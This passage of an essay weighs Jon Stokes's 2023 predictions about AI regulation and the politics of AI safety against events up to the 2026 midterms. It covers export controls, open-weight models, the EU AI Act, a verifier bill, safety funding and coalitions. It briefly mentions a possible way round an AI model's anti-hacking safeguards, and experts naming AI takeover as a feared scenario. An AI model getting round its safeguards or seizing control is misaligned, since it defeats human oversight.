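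Stokes's current view of export controls is less clear. YesPress' *The Many Lives of Jon Stokes*, a profile that cites no sources, credits him with the view that reasoning models change the case for the controls, but doesn't say whether they strengthen or weaken it. His position on licensing is also unclear. In March 2023 he attacked the letter's proposals for oversight, tracking and certification, but that doesn't establish his view on every kind of permit. That June, in the essay RealClearBooks republished, he accepted that rules for AI were certain to come. He expected the first attempt to be a "misguided net negative for humanity", but he also saw a chance for people building and writing about AI to shape the longer debate. Open Source Defense published its own comparison of AI with gun rights in July 2026, but that isn't evidence of Stokes's views.

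### Models anyone can download

Limits are hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the magazine that he did not support a ban.

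A pause by the leading American companies alone would give such rivals time to catch up. Truth on the Market discusses the possibility that an open model could roughly match the best ones within a few quarters. If so, six months is a large part of the lead.

This probably exaggerates the danger of pausing, because it costs less to catch up than to lead. *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* quotes an analysis suggesting that a company catching up needs only a tenth as much computing. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind them would soon have nobody to copy and would have to pay the full cost of new advances themselves. Still, the institute was right in 2023 to insist that a pause include all the key developers, and that condition would be harder to meet now.

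Truth on the Market favours a mix of open and closed models so that defenders can get good tools too, and adds that companies providing access to models are often best placed to stop abuse. Relying on those companies is sensible for models that people use through a company's servers, but it offers little protection once somebody runs a downloaded copy at home. Just Security, a site on law and national security, argues that Chinese open models are spreading in ways far harder to contain than shipments of physical goods.

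### The rules in late 2026

Governments have adopted parts of what the institute asked for, and some use its proxy, computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. GPT-4 is over that threshold on the reported figures, and DeepSeek-V3 is under it. Stokes's objection about scale applies here, but the drafters partly anticipated it by letting the European Commission designate a smaller model on other grounds and letting a developer argue that a larger one poses no such risk.

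Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The makers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote the definition of an incident for finished AI systems and never adapted it for the models inside them. The definition covers death or serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only the last category could plausibly cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The reporting rule fits Stokes's prediction that early rules would be backward-looking fairly well.

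On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, because of a possible way round their safeguards against hacking. The order names the models it covers, so it doesn't need to define "more powerful", and most of Stokes's objections to the letter don't apply to it. But Graylin and Rosenwasser, who describe the order in a Lawfare article, argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

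A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do some of that. It would require independent organisations to verify the most powerful models, monitor their risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. This is weaker than licensing, because a developer would not need official permission to train a model.

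Stokes's complaint about measurement is also relevant to the bill. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill, argues that Congress should license private verifiers rather than pay the federal centre to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet". In 2023 Stokes thought it absurd to set up inspections before anyone knew what to measure, whereas the bill's supporters are counting on the inspectors to work that out.

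## His reading of effective altruism and the politics of AI safety

In 2023, Stokes thought AI safety was dividing people along new lines because it didn't fit the existing culture war. The bill on private verifiers, which has one Republican and one Democratic sponsor, is consistent with that view. In *AI Safety* he calls the subject a "scissor", meaning a statement that splits allies into fierce supporters and fierce opponents. He says newcomers look for the side that seems to be theirs, and when they find that the sides aren't the usual ones, they can pick new allies or keep fighting the old culture war.

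His evidence came mostly from Twitter. On the day he wrote the essay, he watched Geoffrey Miller, a scholar he called "gender critical", side with Gary Marcus, whom he called woke. A far-left user attacked both, fearing that technocrats would end up controlling AI, and Stokes, who calls himself anti-woke, cheered the user on. The example clarifies what he means, but a few people arguing on Twitter can't show how voters will divide.

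### Altman and the effective altruists

Stokes thought outsiders often misread these alliances. A writer for New York magazine had taken Sam Altman for an effective altruist, but in Stokes's view he was the movement's "current number one villain". Stokes said people made the same mistake about the investor Peter Thiel, even though Thiel had called the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a hero to many in EA, the antichrist.

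The magazine's mistake was understandable. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), a hostile history of the movement, recounts that Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and Helen Toner, another effective altruist, later took his seat. In November 2023, she and other directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within days. Landau-Taylor calls the dismissal an attempt by "AI Doomers" to eject him, whereas the board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Stokes had written about the villain eight months earlier, so the episode makes him look perceptive, whatever the directors' motives were.

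Some critics of both movements share Stokes's impression that EA and e/acc supporters are much alike, though people with the same friends and reading can still want opposite policies. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, from November 2023, treats the two philosophies as a thin veneer on Silicon Valley's old impulses. The philosopher Émile Torres goes further and argues that both grew out of the same futurist movements, so even people who now want a slowdown will join the race to build AI once they think it is under control. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, finds some support for this in the behaviour of the leading companies, whose heads signed a warning about extinction and kept racing, but he dismisses much of Torres's case as "grievance archaeology".

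### An alliance of convenience

According to Stokes, x-riskers fear an AI that kills everyone with nanobots, the language police fear a chatbot that repeats a racial stereotype, and each camp thinks the other's worry is silly. He expected their shared wish to slow AI to outweigh this contempt. Most of the camps would merge into what he called Butlerianism, after the crusade in the novel *Dune* against every machine that imitates the mind, even pocket calculators. Some would join because of philosophical objections to AI and others for convenience. Everyone else would be in e/acc, which he thought was increasingly outnumbered.

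Häggström, a mathematician who sympathises with the x-riskers, shows why the merger was not inevitable. He divides the field into three camps, AI ethics (roughly Stokes's language police), AI safety and accelerationism, and points out that people have proposed an alliance of each pair against the third. In a public debate in June 2023, for instance, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI posed no existential risk. Häggström wants the ethics and safety camps to unite against accelerationism, the alliance Stokes dreaded.

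Häggström also found that the hostility came mostly from ethicists, who often told safety researchers to stop distracting the public. He found few safety researchers saying the same to ethicists. The two groups may not be competing for attention. He cites an experiment in which people became more willing to support work on AI ethics after learning about AI safety concerns. If the result holds outside the laboratory, the two groups have less to overcome than Stokes supposed.

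### Who pays for the warnings

Stokes places many x-riskers in EA circles, but he doesn't discuss who funds them in his essay. Other people have made the charge that donors manufacture the fear. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

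Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Landau-Taylor lists a $10.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy to RAND in 2023 for work on AI governance, and about $15 million for smaller AI policy groups in 2024. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz provides most of the money for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. More recently, the institute has paid for videos and other online material about AI's dangers, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

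Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. Industry-backed campaigners say the rules "doomers" want would favour Anthropic, and its investors could gain from rules that hurt its rivals more than the company itself. Anthropic answers that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. Some people in the safety movement dislike the connection for a different reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many of his allies risk being too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

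The industry also has plenty of money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums), had reported raising more than $75 million by this spring and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company supplied much of the money. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push for them.

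Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), in The Intercept, tracked spending by Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises his figures, which show that the two groups spent $50.7 million on the primaries. This included $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. He lost in June. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. The investor Marc Andreessen has complained of "unaccountable dark money" behind warnings about AI, but his own side seems to have such funding too.

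None of this funding shows whether the warnings are true. A donor can pay for a sound argument, and Leading the Future's backers could be right about regulation even though they stand to profit. Money does affect which arguments people hear. But if donors set out to frighten the public about extinction, they have had little success. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among their worries about AI, below losing jobs and damage to human relationships. Sacks would need to explain why people worry more about these other things if donors manufactured a scare about extinction.

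Many of the people who gave the warnings also had no evident tie to EA. More than 33,000 people signed the pause letter, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Gary Marcus, whom Stokes puts among the language police. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The people who do worry also disagree about what they fear, which would be odd if they were part of a coordinated campaign. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with experts in the field, the most common disaster scenario was an AI takeover, but some of the experts rejected its assumptions or worried more about extreme inequality and collapsing institutions.

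### Violence

Stokes also described a Twitter audio discussion among e/acc supporters. It opened with the questions of why x-riskers hadn't yet killed any AI researchers or accelerationists, and when they would start. Stokes was reporting other people's words, and he gave no evidence that anyone was planning such killings. He then turned immediately to the airstrikes Yudkowsky had proposed. The pairing is unfair because Yudkowsky wanted states to carry them out.

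In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, according to Transformer. He had written online about existential risk, and had reportedly posted 34 messages as "Butlerian Jihadist" on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

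Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". That rhetoric may have played some part, and at least one safety group, the Center for AI Safety, had already worried about such language. It had parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after just over two weeks, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

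Even so, one alleged attacker is weak evidence about the thousands of people who share his fear, and a belief can be true even if it leads some people to violence. Transformer found that people in AI safety were quick to condemn the attack, while many of those who celebrated it online came from outside Silicon Valley and seemed to be enjoying an assault on a billionaire. It also points out that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to the violence against oil executives that we might expect from Lehane's explanation.

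### The forecast and the 2026 midterms

Parts of Stokes's coalition have appeared. The Future of Life Institute says Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders endorsed a declaration calling for "Keeping Humans In Charge". In February, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares met Sanders at their institute's offices. For years before that, their circle had treated persuading the public as a distraction. Blaze Media quotes Bannon calling AI "the central issue of our time" and counts the Vatican among the groups that share his alarm.

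The November midterms then showed how many votes a campaign against part of the AI industry could win. Democrats won control of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that they also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with platforms that were tough on data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures to restrain data centres, according to Arria's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). In South Carolina, Senator Darline Graham, who had received $4.5 million of AI money, lost to a challenger whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline".

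It is harder to say how much AI contributed to the result. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI "boosters". That number means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, and voters were also concerned about the president, the cost of living and corruption. The results are also a poor test of the effect of the industry's money. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, but by Sledge's count only 5 per cent of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

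Most of the voters who turned against data centres don't fit the Butlerian label well. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community, but someone can worry about noise, water use and electricity bills and still use a chatbot every day. Graham's opponent attacked her for caring more about a data centre than about living expenses, which is not an objection to thinking machines themselves.

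Newsweek's scores for members of Congress partly support Stokes's idea that AI cuts across the old divisions. The average Republican and the average Democrat scored similarly on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centres, the issue that mattered most in the campaign. On a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

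X-riskers disagree about whether to join the populists. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a mass movement would drop extinction risk in favour of whatever draws a crowd. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, thinks Congress will ignore safety advocates who stay out of politics. Some people on the right whom Stokes might have expected to join have refused outright. Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* argues that such a war would repeat the mistakes of the one in *Dune*, though its author's readers had assumed he supported one.

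The other camp is no more united. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes two letters from July. In the first, 235 companies defended open-weight models. Nvidia and Amazon signed it, OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic did not sign. Four days later, 1,324 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. These employees build the most capable models in the world and want to be able to slow automated AI research, so they belong in neither of Stokes's two camps.

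Leicht's *Failing the Future*, written in the spring of 2026, argues for another position that Stokes left out. Leicht wanted fast progress but thought its supporters would lose to the populists unless they accepted some regulation, probably including independent oversight of AI companies. Stokes also has not acted much as if he were at war with Butlerians. He gave a hopeful talk in Wyoming to an audience that, by his account, included "not a few" admirers of "Uncle Ted", Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial technology.

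Stokes's forecast could still prove more accurate. Leicht warned that when two groups of super PACs fight over the same few districts, they turn a complicated subject into a choice for or against AI, and politicians in the middle find it safer to keep quiet. He expects the 2028 presidential primaries to make this worse, because they reward candidates on the populist wings of both parties.
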